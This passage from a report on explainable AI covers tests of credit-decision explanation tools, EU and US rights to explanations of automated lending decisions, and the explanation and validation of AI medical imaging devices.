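Some versions of SHAP avoid this by filling in values that normally occur together, but they can give points to an unused input if it correlates with one the model uses. That may be acceptable for a data scientist exploring patterns, but it would be a mistake on an adverse action notice, since the commentary requires the reasons to relate only to factors that the lender's system actually scored. Lenders are safer using a version that gives unused inputs zero, and either removing near-duplicates before training or grouping them before ranking.

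### Tests of vendors' explanation tools

Many lenders would buy explainability software rather than write it. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford to test whether the products on the market find the right inputs. Blattner and Spiess knew of no other public, independent evaluation of such tools for consumer lending. JPMorgan Chase helped fund the project.

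Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Five of them supplied reasons for refusals, and the researchers added four versions of the open-source tools SHAP and LIME. The data came from one of the three big US credit bureaus and covered people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. The researchers built two simple models with 44 inputs (a logistic regression and a small neural network) and two complex models with 652 inputs (a larger neural network and a gradient-boosted model made with XGBoost software).

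Each tool had to name four drivers of the refusal for each of 3,000 applicants whom the XGBoost model put above a 10% risk of default. Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect tests:

- **Similar applicants.** They looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named inputs. If the model approved that person, something other than those four inputs must have mattered.
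- **Changed inputs.** They moved the four inputs in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted risk fell, compared with changing four inputs at random.

| Model and source of the four inputs | Similar applicants approved | Average change in predicted risk | Refused applicants approved after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models, SHAP ranked by harm to the applicant | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
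| Complex models, LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Complex models, random choice | 33% | 0 points | 2% |
| Logistic regression, SHAP ranked by harm to the applicant | 9% | −7 points | 9% |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 18% | −12 points | 16% |
| Logistic regression, random choice | 27% | +1 point | 2% |

For the complex models, the best SHAP tools clearly identified inputs that mattered, while LIME did only slightly better than chance. A lender that used LIME on a boosted-tree model would often have sent applicants the wrong reasons. LIME did well on the logistic regression, where it beat SHAP on the second test. This may be because LIME fits a straight-line model, and logistic regression is close to one.

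The way a tool ranked inputs also made a large difference. Two of the SHAP tools ranked them by the absolute size of their Shapley values, ignoring whether they raised or lowered the risk. With these tools, the model approved between 15% and 24% of the similar applicants, probably because this ranking can list an input that helped an applicant as a reason for refusal. For example, if a twenty-year credit history lowers an applicant's risk by more than any other input changes it, "length of history" becomes the top reason for refusal. One of these tools came from a vendor, so a lender cannot assume that a commercial product avoids the error.

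Even good tools often disagreed. On the complex models, two SHAP tools that ranked by harm had on average 1.8 of their four drivers in common for the same applicant. Blattner and Spiess conclude that most of this disagreement disappears when related inputs count as the same, but their results only partly support this. Grouping inputs by what they describe, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, raised the agreement to just under 2.3 out of four. Grouping them by loan product raised it to 3.1, but this grouping had only four categories, so tools would often agree by chance. The choice of model also affected which drivers were identified. When the same type of SHAP tool was used to explain the XGBoost model and the larger neural network, only 30% of the drivers matched, although the two models were almost equally accurate.

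The companies' second task was to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. The law does not require this, but many applicants want to know it. For XGBoost, the tools proposed an average of 62 changes per applicant, and with those changes the model would still have approved only 36% of applicants. One tool reached 98% by proposing 235 changes. For the logistic regression, the tools proposed about eight changes per applicant and the model would have approved 80%, but more than a quarter of the proposed changes were larger than any the researchers had observed over a year.

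For 37% of the applicants whom XGBoost refused, the reasons for refusal and the proposed changes had no input in common. As with the linear score, a true reason for refusal can be bad advice about what to change. The difficulty arises partly because the sample included people far above the 10% limit whom no realistic change would have helped.

The study could not test how lenders turn the inputs that drove a decision into the reason codes in the letter, because the credit bureau insisted on hiding the names of some inputs. Good results for SHAP mean that a lender can start from the right inputs, but it could still misdescribe them. No consumers read the explanations in the study.

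### Interpretable models and the FICO challenge

Cynthia Rudin, who criticises post-hoc explanations, would avoid most of these problems by using a model that people can read. Her argument is especially strong for adverse action notices, because the law requires lenders to give the actual reasons.

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit scores, ran the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge with Google and several universities. FICO released data on about 10,000 applicants for home equity credit lines, with 23 inputs each, and asked entrants to build a black-box model and explain it. Rudin's team at Duke University submitted a readable model instead. It sorted the inputs into ten groups, calculated a risk score for each group, and combined the scores. The team found it about as accurate as the black boxes they had tried, and FICO gave them a special award. An IBM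 team that had also used readable rules won first prize.

Lenders and their suppliers reply that complex models predict better. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, a 2021 review written partly by staff of the card company Discover and of several vendors, describes a perception that machine learning makes credit decisions faster and more accurate. One competition does not refute this, especially as FICO's data had only 23 inputs, which left few patterns for a complex model to find. A large lender may have hundreds of inputs and millions of past loans.

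Blattner and Spiess's results offer some support for the lenders. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who defaulted than to one who did not. This was 87% for XGBoost and 82% for logistic regression. On a large loan book, a gap of five percentage points could be worth a lot of money, and could also lead lenders to approve reliable borrowers whom the simpler model would have refused.

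The comparison favours XGBoost, though, because it had 652 inputs and an automated search for the best settings, while the logistic regression had 44 inputs and settings chosen by trial and error. It is fairer to compare XGBoost with a model that one of the companies built from just 20 inputs, using a method designed for interpretability. The study does not report which score belongs to this model, but the lowest among the six company models was 84.4%, so it was at most 2.7 points behind XGBoost and may have been level with it. Rudin would still want to see whether a person could follow the model's calculation, since the company kept the method secret.

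As a compromise, a lender can constrain the complex model. One company trained a version of XGBoost in which most inputs could move the predicted risk in only one direction, so that, for example, more missed payments could never improve a score. This prevents some absurd reasons for refusal, but the model had 192 inputs, and explaining it still required SHAP. Since the gap in performance between complex and readable models may be small, a lender that chooses a complex model for credit decisions ought to show that a well-built readable one does worse on the lender's own data.

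Even with a readable model, the main reason given for a refusal can depend on the group the applicant is compared with. This happened with the three-factor linear score, which is about as readable as a model can be. But a lender using such a score could show applicants their points on every factor beside the points needed to pass, so that they could see what would be enough. The law does not require this disclosure, and lenders that regard their scoring as a trade secret have a reason not to offer it.

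## Explaining credit decisions to applicants in Europe

US lenders have to tell applicants why they were refused. In the European Union, the main right to an explanation applies on request. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when it makes an important decision about them by automated means. The GDPR does not define this phrase, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted it in February 2025 in a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract.

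### A refused phone contract

The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a customer known as CK. A mobile operator refused her a contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company then called Bisnode, had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment.

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of its assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that it did not have to disclose anything more because of its trade secrets. It had sent CK a score and told her that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data. In October 2019 an Austrian court found this insufficient, and the decision became final. The company sent nothing further, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that CK had received enough information. She then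 took the matter to Vienna's administrative court.

That court saw clear signs that the company's reply was wrong as well as incomplete. The score CK received implied very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal was that she could not pay €10 a month.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said CK needed at least:

- the personal data that the company had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
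- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different people get the same value, as when everyone in one age band gets the same points.

With these, CK or an adviser could have recalculated the score. The expert also wanted the company to supply a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its explanation. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires.

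### What the company has to explain

The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show the person which of their data the company used. A company cannot avoid this duty by pointing out that its model is complex. The Court based its reasoning on the GDPR right to contest an automated decision, which is of little use to someone who does not know the reasons for the decision.

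Handing over a complex formula does not meet this standard, and neither does describing every step of the calculation. Consider the applicant with a 34% predicted risk of default whose lender refuses anyone above 20%. If the lender sent its whole model, the applicant would receive several hundred decision trees and still not know what had gone wrong. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. For this applicant, the lender could write:

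> We estimated a 34% risk that you would not repay, and we refuse applications above 20%. The estimate used your income and your debts. With the same income and a typical level of debt, it would have been 16%, and we would have approved the loan.

A counterfactual explanation fits the Court's suggestion most closely. A scorecard could also satisfy the ruling if the lender showed the applicant's points next to the pass mark, although a scorecard with a thousand lines would fail for the same reason as the formula. Shapley values could work too, if the lender put them into plain words and named the comparison group. LIME is riskier for complex models, given its poor results in Blattner and Spiess's tests. A lender that relied on it might describe a procedure it had not applied.

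A global ranking of inputs is probably no longer enough to explain a credit decision to an applicant. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, describes a 2023 ruling in which an Amsterdam appeal court required a company to disclose only the overall weights of its factors, not the reasons for the individual result. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), has since interpreted the CJEU's judgment as requiring more. In a letter to the trade body for credit-scoring companies, it warned that a blanket description would probably not be enough and that the answer must address the individual's own case, and it reminded companies that it can fine them.

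The CJEU's standard makes explanations easier to read but does little to help people check them. "We gave equal weighting to your data" is short and clear, but in CK's case it was apparently untrue. The expert's list would have let her check it. The Court did not adopt that list as a minimum, but it gave her other ways to find out whether an answer is false. She can demand the data the company holds on her and the credit profile it sent to the phone operator. If that profile differs from the score she received, the company must explain how it arrived at the profile.

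The right is also limited to fully automated decisions. The CJEU had already interpreted this limit narrowly in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As Górski explains, an agency's score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. An agency therefore cannot avoid the duty to explain by saying that the lender made the decision.

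### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a company's trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country cannot settle the question in advance. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores the expert wanted.

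A lender can therefore no longer end the matter by citing a trade secret. The applicant may still never see the formula, but an official with the power to demand it can compare it with the explanation. This is a reasonable compromise, since few applicants could use the formula anyway. But it depends on the authority having staff who can read a credit model, and on the applicant being willing to pursue a complaint. CK's case took more than five years to get from a final decision in her favour to the CJEU's judgment. The national court still has to decide the dispute, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

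### What applicants receive

CK's case shows what one company sent, but it dates from 2019 or earlier. Companies answer requests like hers in private letters, so outsiders mainly see the replies that lead to a dispute, which are probably worse than average. The surveys of banks do not show what a typical reply contains.

Górski cites research in which banks preferred simple models that were accurate enough, and used the models' readability mainly to improve them rather than to inform customers. Górski reports similar experience. In the interviews described earlier, most explanations also stayed inside the firm. None of this evidence covers what European lenders have sent to applicants since the February 2025 ruling, so it is unclear whether the letters have improved.

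### The AI Act and its new timetable

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, gives people another right to an explanation. They can ask the organisation that made a decision about them what role an AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human made with the help of a model, as when a loan officer reviews a score before refusing an application.

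Article 86 applies only to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. Credit scoring is listed because a score can determine whether someone gets a loan, housing, electricity or a phone line. A third right, in the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, covers consumer loans specifically.

| Right to an explanation | Decisions covered | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Fully automated decisions, including scores that a lender draws on strongly | In force since 2018 |
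| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Consumer loans where the credit check involves automated processing of personal data | Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on a high-risk system, even if a person makes them | Start date of 2 August 2026, but doubtful for existing credit models |

The doubt about Article 86 comes from changes the EU made in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The date for Annex III uses, which include credit assessment according to the National Law Review, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028.

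The postponement covers three sections of the Act's Chapter III. The European Commission's *Article 86* shows that Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it kept its original date. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, so a lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk yet. The amended Article 111 gives lenders a stronger argument. If a high-risk system was in use before the new date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, this exempts every credit model now in service, and a lender that never makes a significant change could stay exempt. A court might disagree, since lawmakers left Article 86 unchanged, but an applicant refused credit today would do better to rely on the GDPR or the directive.

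Courts began asking about Article 86 before it applied. Covington's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision Making* (2025) lists one case's questions, including whether a consumer can demand the algorithm itself. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, identified a second case and judged that neither could yet succeed under Article 86.

Article 86 may add little for borrowers even when it takes full effect. A commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc expects it to remain secondary to the GDPR. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and Górski concludes that the directive displaces it for credit scoring. That is probably correct for ordinary consumer loans but too broad for credit scoring as a whole. CK's phone contract was not a loan, and the directive does not cover mortgages. If an employee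 made the decision in such a case with the help of a score, the GDPR right might not apply either, and Article 86 would then provide the right to an explanation.

### A test of explanations on 8,860 people

A clear explanation does not necessarily help people notice that a decision is wrong. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports an online experiment that tested this with 8,860 adults. The FCA has no specific rule requiring lenders to explain how AI affects credit decisions, but it expects firms to give customers the information they need and, where appropriate, to test whether their messages work.

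Each participant judged five invented credit applications and earned money for correct answers. They saw the applicant's details, the algorithm's decision and one of four explanations, chosen at random:

- **All the data:** everything available to the algorithm, including items it ignored, with the source of each and the average for past applicants.
- **Important inputs:** only the inputs that the algorithm used, with their importance and whether they helped or hurt.
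- **Combination:** the important inputs together with their sources and averages.
- **Combination plus rule:** the same, with the exact rule that the algorithm had followed.

Two of the five decisions were correct, and at least 93% of participants in every group recognised each as correct. The other three were wrongful refusals. In one, the algorithm had recorded a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In another, it refused someone purely because of past debt collection, although they had an income of £180,000 and were using only 11% of their available credit. In the third, it ignored an income of £280,000.

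| Outcome | All the data | Important inputs | Combination | Combination plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions judged correctly, on average | 82% | −3 points | −4 | −7 |
| Spotted the wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Spotted reliance on one input | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Spotted the ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Knew which input mattered most | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
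| Understood the algorithm's role | 46% | −5 | −1 | −12 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

The last three columns show the difference from the first group in percentage points. People who learned more about how the algorithm worked were better at naming its most important input, but worse at noticing that its reasoning was poor. They also felt more confident, like the fraud analysts who saw Shapley values. The rule caused much of the decline in noticing poor reasoning. Adding it to the combined explanation cut the share who spotted reliance on one input from 71% to 59%.

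Belton and colleagues suggest that participants who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it instead of asking whether it was a good rule. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment was not designed to test it. Wrong data was easier to catch because participants could compare two numbers, and the shorter lists may have made the mismatch more noticeable.

The answers treated as correct for the two cases of poor reasoning are debatable, because they came from the researchers' own simplified predictions of who would miss a payment. A cautious lender might reasonably refuse someone with recent debt collections despite a high income, so some participants who accepted that refusal may have had a sensible view of lending. Because every group received some information, the study cannot establish whether a poor explanation is worse than none.

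No group received a counterfactual explanation like the one the CJEU suggested. The exact rule came closest, since it contains the thresholds an applicant had to meet. Its poor result is a reason to test counterfactuals on real applicants before lenders adopt them widely. They may tell people what to change but do little to prompt them to ask whether the lender should have used that information.

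### Explaining a score and justifying a refusal

Górski describes a similar problem in an argument published in August 2026. Developers designed explanation methods for their own needs, but a refused applicant needs something to act on. If a lender sends the applicant raw output from those methods, or merely admits that AI was involved, it formally complies but the applicant learns nothing useful. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction". He wants lenders to give a justification that sets out the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, and shows how they support the decision.

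The argument draws on a distinction between how people reach a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge must justify a verdict with reasons that stand up in law, but nobody expects the judge to describe the brain activity behind it. The judge also cannot simply say that an expert witness recommended the outcome. In Górski's view, a bank likewise should not be able to say simply that the score was too low.

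This argument is strong in cases like the following hypothetical refusal. Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's income, her debts and the repayment records of the people in her phone contacts. It predicts a 24% risk of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 20%. The lender tells her that the prediction would have been 17% if her contacts had repaid their own loans on time. This explanation is accurate, short and specific to her, so it would probably satisfy the CJEU's standard.

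The explanation still does not show that the refusal was lawful. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess people on relevant and accurate information about their own income, expenses and other financial circumstances. Missed payments by the applicant's contacts are part of other people's finances. More detail about the model would not solve this. Górski proposes that the lender should also have to say why it considered the contacts relevant, which it would struggle to do.

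But suppose the lender sends only a justification, saying that her debts are high for her income and that it has a duty to lend responsibly. Both statements may be true, and the letter reads like a sound legal argument, but it is misleading because the model would have approved her with the same debts. She would never learn about the contacts, so she could not challenge their use. The comparison with judges is weakest here, because an appeal court can check a judge's reasons against the evidence, whereas the applicant cannot see the model.

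The CJEU's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" guards against this kind of letter. Górski is less opposed to explanation methods than the paper's title suggests, and would let lenders use them to find out what the model did and then present the results in a form applicants can use. Górski also suggests that language models could draft the justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules because such models can invent facts. Fluent drafting would make the misleading letter about debts easier to produce, so a lender should check the stated reason against the credit model before sending the letter. In this example, changing only the contacts' records would turn the refusal into an approval.

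## AI medical devices on the market

A company that sells AI software to hospitals has to convince a regulator, and regulators mostly ask for evidence that the product works, not for the reasons behind each output. A lender, by contrast, may have to explain each refusal to the applicant. Some medical products do show doctors a heat map or another explanation, but the public documents rarely indicate whether anyone has tested these explanations.

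### How many devices there are

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before companies can sell them, and it publishes a list of those that use AI. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries in the version of 4 September 2026, which covers decisions up to the end of June. Radiology accounted for 1,230 (76.2%), followed by cardiovascular devices with 154 and neurology with 73. The FDA authorised 18 AI devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025.

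The FDA's list has fewer separate products than entries, because a new version of a device can get its own entry. Alshahrani grouped the versions together and counted 1,195 devices. However, the FDA finds devices mainly by searching its documents for AI-related terms, and it warns that the list is incomplete. The list also doesn't show how many hospitals use a device, if any do.

Europe has no equivalent list. Companies need a CE mark to sell a medical device in the EU, but *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* notes that the EU's device database records whether a product is software, not whether it uses AI. For radiology alone, *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen et al., 2021) found 100 CE-marked AI products on the market in April 2020. This count excludes software that reconstructs images inside the scanner, which the FDA's list includes, so the two counts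 are not comparable.

### What the user sees

Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* that the most common use of AI in these devices is to measure things in images. Other products give the user different kinds of output, and several of the examples below come from the 14 radiology products that Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) examined in Europe for *A trustworthy AI reality-check*.

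| What the user gets | Example | What a radiologist can check |
|---|---|---|
| An outline or box | AI-RAD Companion outlines the prostate on a scan and estimates its volume | Whether the outline fits the organ |
| A score | Virtual Nodule Clinic predicts whether a lung nodule that the user selects is malignant | Little, until there is a biopsy or a later scan |
| A place in the queue | Annalise Enterprise looks for 124 findings on chest X-rays and helps to order the worklist | Whether the finding is there, once they open the image |
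| A result of "normal" | Oxipit ChestLink identifies normal chest X-rays | The whole image, which takes away the time saved |
| A heat map | Software colours the part of a lung that raised its score | Whether that part looks abnormal |
| A cleaner picture | A scanner uses AI to reduce noise | Little, without the unprocessed picture |

Of the boxes and heat maps that devices display, only the heat maps come from an explanation method. A box is often part of the network's own output, because developers trained the network on lesions with marked positions. A heat map, also called a saliency map, is calculated separately, and the network behind it may have learned only whether a disease is present, not where. The two can look much the same on a screen, so it is hard to tell from product descriptions how many devices provide explanations.

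Users may not notice the AI in imaging equipment such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners. Alshahrani found that 399 of the entries on the FDA's list of AI devices, about a quarter, fell under product codes for such equipment.

*Explainable AI in radiology*, a white paper from Italy's radiology society, suggests that explanations may matter little when radiologists can check and correct the output before they sign a report. This is convincing for an outline of the prostate but less so for a malignancy score, because a radiologist cannot verify a 70% chance of cancer by looking at a nodule. Checking the boxes that software draws around nodules also does not catch the nodules it missed, because those have no box.

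In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study from November 2026 about chest X-ray software, radiologists named the heat map and a confidence level for each finding as the most essential features. One said the heat map "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw". Some also wanted the software to explain its conclusion. Extra confidence is only useful if the map is right, and the fraud analysts who saw Shapley values became more confident without becoming reliably more accurate.

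### What companies disclose

Fehr and colleagues examined how much the public can find out about AI products that doctors already use. In January 2023 they took all 14 products in risk class IIb from an independent catalogue of radiology software. An error by a device in this class could seriously harm a patient or lead to surgery. For each product, one researcher searched the company's website for up to ten minutes, read open-access papers with authors from the company, and checked the EU database. The researcher answered 55 questions about each product, giving one point for full information, half a point for partial information and zero for none.

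The scores ranged from 3.5 points (6.4%) to 33.5 points (60.9%), with a median of 29.1%. Products without an open-access paper scored at most 11.8%.

| Information available at least in part | Products, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| What goes into the software and what comes out | 14 |
| Performance results | 10 |
| Comparison with a human expert | 8 |
| Explanation of outputs for the user | 6 |
| Where the training data came from | 5 |
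| Performance in different demographic groups | 5 |
| Test of the explanations | 1 |
| Analysis of how certain the predictions are | 0 |

Six of the 14 products explained their outputs to users, but only one company, the maker of the breast cancer software Transpara, had published a test of whether the explanation marked the right place. The other companies may have run tests and kept the results private, or given them only to hospitals and regulators. The search was also short, though a doctor with a question about a product would probably not search for longer.

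Most of the 55 questions are about the data, the testing and the company's safeguards. Apparently only two are about explanations of outputs, so a product could score zero on both and still reach 96%. A high transparency score is therefore no evidence that a product explains its outputs, and a product that provides a heat map for every image can still score badly.

Fehr and colleagues give the example of melanoma-detection software trained mostly on images of white skin. A doctor who read a record of the training data would know not to rely on the software for a patient with dark skin. A heat map over the mole would not reveal this limitation. However, the record would not explain why the software gave that particular mole a high score.

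US documents have similar gaps. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 audit of the FDA's published decision summaries, found that the summaries omitted the demographics of study patients for 95.5% of devices and an assessment of bias for 91.3%. These figures measure disclosure about data and testing, not how many US devices come with a heat map. The European count of six out of 14 is therefore more direct evidence on explanations, though the sample is small and the count is almost four years old.

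### Why regulators accept test results

Companies can bring a device to the US market by three main routes. The most common is the 510(k), which requires the company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Alshahrani found that 1,553 of the 1,614 entries (96.2%) took this route. Another 40 went through De Novo, which is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, and 21 went through premarket approval, which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness for high-risk devices.

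Suppose a company wants to sell software that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The company states the intended use, such as moving suspicious X-rays of adults to the top of the queue, and names a similar product already on sale. It then tests the software on 1,000 X-rays, 200 of which show a collapsed lung according to radiologists. The software flags 184 of these 200, a sensitivity of 92%, and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800, a specificity of 95%. The regulator can compare these results with the older product's. The label shows users what the software is for, how well it did and on which patients.

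Test results can help a doctor interpret a flag even if nobody knows why the software flagged that particular X-ray. In the test, 184 of the 224 flags were correct, or 82%. On a ward where only 2% of patients have a collapsed lung, 1,000 X-rays would include 20 cases. The software would flag about 18 of these and 49 of the other patients, so only about 27% of its flags would be correct. A doctor who knows only the 82% figure may trust a flag too much and treat the patient without looking at the image again. This is one reason the label should describe the make-up of the test group.

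Rules for AI medical devices place little emphasis on explanations. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that regulators rely mainly on performance tests and development documents, and that the EU's device rules do not require explainable models. The US, Canadian and UK regulators have published joint principles on transparency. According to *Physics-Informed and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Nanomaterial-Based Biosensors*, companies should communicate a device's intended use, performance and limitations under these principles, but its logic or explainability only "when available". The EU's AI Act will require interpretable outputs from AI in medical devices, but only from August 2028.

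Companies also have no accepted way to prove that an explanation is good. Four FDA scientists, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, note that experts on medical imaging have not agreed on a definition of explainability, let alone on how to measure it. Writing in their own names, they propose four tests, in this order:

1. **Consistency.** The explanation should stay much the same after a small change to the image, such as a slight rotation.
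2. **Plausibility.** It should mark the area that an expert would mark.
3. **Fidelity.** It should reflect what the model actually used. One check is to replace the model's learned settings with random ones. If the heat map hardly changes, it did not depend on what the model had learned.
4. **Usefulness.** Doctors should do the task better or faster with the explanation than without it.

The usefulness test comes last because it takes doctors' time, and the earlier tests can weed out bad explanations first. Lago and colleagues tried the first three tests on heat maps made by two methods, using 150 synthetic mammograms, half with a lesion. When they lowered the simulated radiation dose or rotated the image, the heat maps changed noticeably, although the model's accuracy stayed stable. A radiologist could get a different explanation for the same breast because of a scanner setting that did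 not affect the diagnosis.

Their proposal leaves pass marks to each application. A company that adds a heat map may therefore have to defend it without an agreed standard, whereas sensitivity and specificity have been routine measures in medicine for decades. This is probably a large part of why companies justify their products more often with clinical validation (tests of the device's performance on patients or their data) than with explanations.

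Software that writes text could present reasons that users cannot fully check. In November 2026, Harrison.ai announced that the FDA had given Breakthrough Device designation to its software for drafting radiology reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation is not an authorisation to sell. A draft might say that a white patch in the left lung suggests pneumonia, which reads like a reason. The radiologist can check whether the patch is there, but not whether it led the model to write "pneumonia". In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to assess the risks of generative AI devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

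### Testing saliency maps against radiologists

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested whether saliency maps mark the right part of a chest X-ray. They trained neural networks on CheXpert, a large public collection of X-rays, to recognise ten findings, including enlarged hearts, collapsed lungs, and support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. They then used seven saliency methods to make a heat map for each finding.

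Two radiologists outlined the findings on the test images to provide the reference answer. A separate group of radiologists outlined them too, so that the researchers could compare the heat maps with human performance. The researchers turned each heat map into an outline by keeping only its hotter areas, and used two measures:

- **Overlap** is the area that two outlines share, divided by the total area that they cover. If each covers 100 squares and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 33%.
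- **Hit rate** is the share of images in which the single hottest point of the map falls inside the reference outline. This is less strict. On one X-ray with fluid around the lung, the overlap was under 8% but the hottest point was still a hit.

The best method overall was Grad-CAM, which calculates how strongly each region of the image contributes to the network's score. On average, its overlap was 26.6% worse than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% worse. It did worst on lung lesions, where the gaps were 76.2% and 65.9%. But Grad-CAM had a better overlap than the radiologists on two findings. One was consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, and there its overlap was 56.1% better. Consolidation often has blurred edges, so the radiologists may have disagreed about where its edges were.

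The gap was larger for findings that were small or had complex shapes. The Decoder's *Clinical AI widespread method performs poorly in benchmark* says one suspected cause is that the methods produce maps of only 14 by 14 squares and stretch them over images of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. If an X-ray shows an area 40 centimetres wide, each square is nearly 3 centimetres wide, so the map cannot mark an area as small as a one-centimetre nodule.

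The main comparison included only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the finding, so a misplaced map did not mean the network had missed it. The network was very good at recognising support devices, but the hottest point of the map fell on the device in only 36% of cases. A radiologist who rejected every result with a misplaced hottest point would have discarded 64% of these correct detections. The maps were better when the network was more confident, so a badly placed map may justify a second look, but it is weak evidence of a mistake.

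In Lago's terms, this was a test of plausibility rather than fidelity. Suppose a network recognises collapsed lungs by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat them. A map that accurately highlighted the drain would count as a miss, while one that wrongly highlighted the lung would count as a hit. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the network or the saliency method caused a poor result. The cause makes little difference to a radiologist who wants to know where to look, because the map points to the wrong place either way.

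When the results came out, clinical practices were already using these maps for quality assurance of AI chest X-ray readings, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the research, told reporters that the maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

### The "false hope" argument

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a more general case against relying on explanations for individual patients. They argue that current methods cannot fulfil the common hope that explanations will help doctors decide when to trust a model, because the doctor still has to work out what each explanation means.

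Suppose software reports pneumonia and colours the lower part of the left lung to explain its finding. That area contains a white patch, part of the heart's outline and several ribs, and the colouring does not show which of these mattered. The doctor would look for a white patch, and so assumes that the software did too. But the colouring could look exactly the same if the software had relied on the heart's outline, so the explanation would be reassuring whether or not the software's reasons were good. Babic and colleagues made a similar argument in the same year and called the result "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

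Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous validation instead, on data from the developers' own setting and from elsewhere, and they warn against making explanations a condition for using a model. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades on the basis of trials and long experience, without fully understanding how it relieves pain. Unlike a tablet, which has the same ingredients in every hospital, a model can become less accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner, so validation of software has to continue after the sale.

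Defenders of explanations reply that explanations help people find errors and shortcuts that can't be seen in an accuracy figure. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* describes a study of software that predicts cardiac risk from heart traces. With LIME-style explanations, cardiologists could check that the alerts depended on the shape of the heartbeat and not on incidental demographic details. The review also cites audits in which researchers used SHAP to find biases in hospital triage software. The audits are better evidence that explanations help, because in the heart study the explanations agreed with what the experts already believed, and Ghassemi and colleagues expect people to be too easily convinced when that happens.

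Shortcuts in imaging models can be easy to miss in test results. Suppose a company trains a pneumonia model on X-rays from two hospitals, one of which treats much sicker patients and puts a metal marker in the corner of every image. The model learns that the marker predicts pneumonia, and it scores well on new images from the same two hospitals. A test at a third hospital would show a drop in accuracy but not the cause. A heat map that highlighted the corner would suggest the marker was responsible, and the developer could check by covering it and running the model again. But a heat map would help little if the sicker patients' X-rays were instead slightly darker all over, because that shortcut has no particular location.

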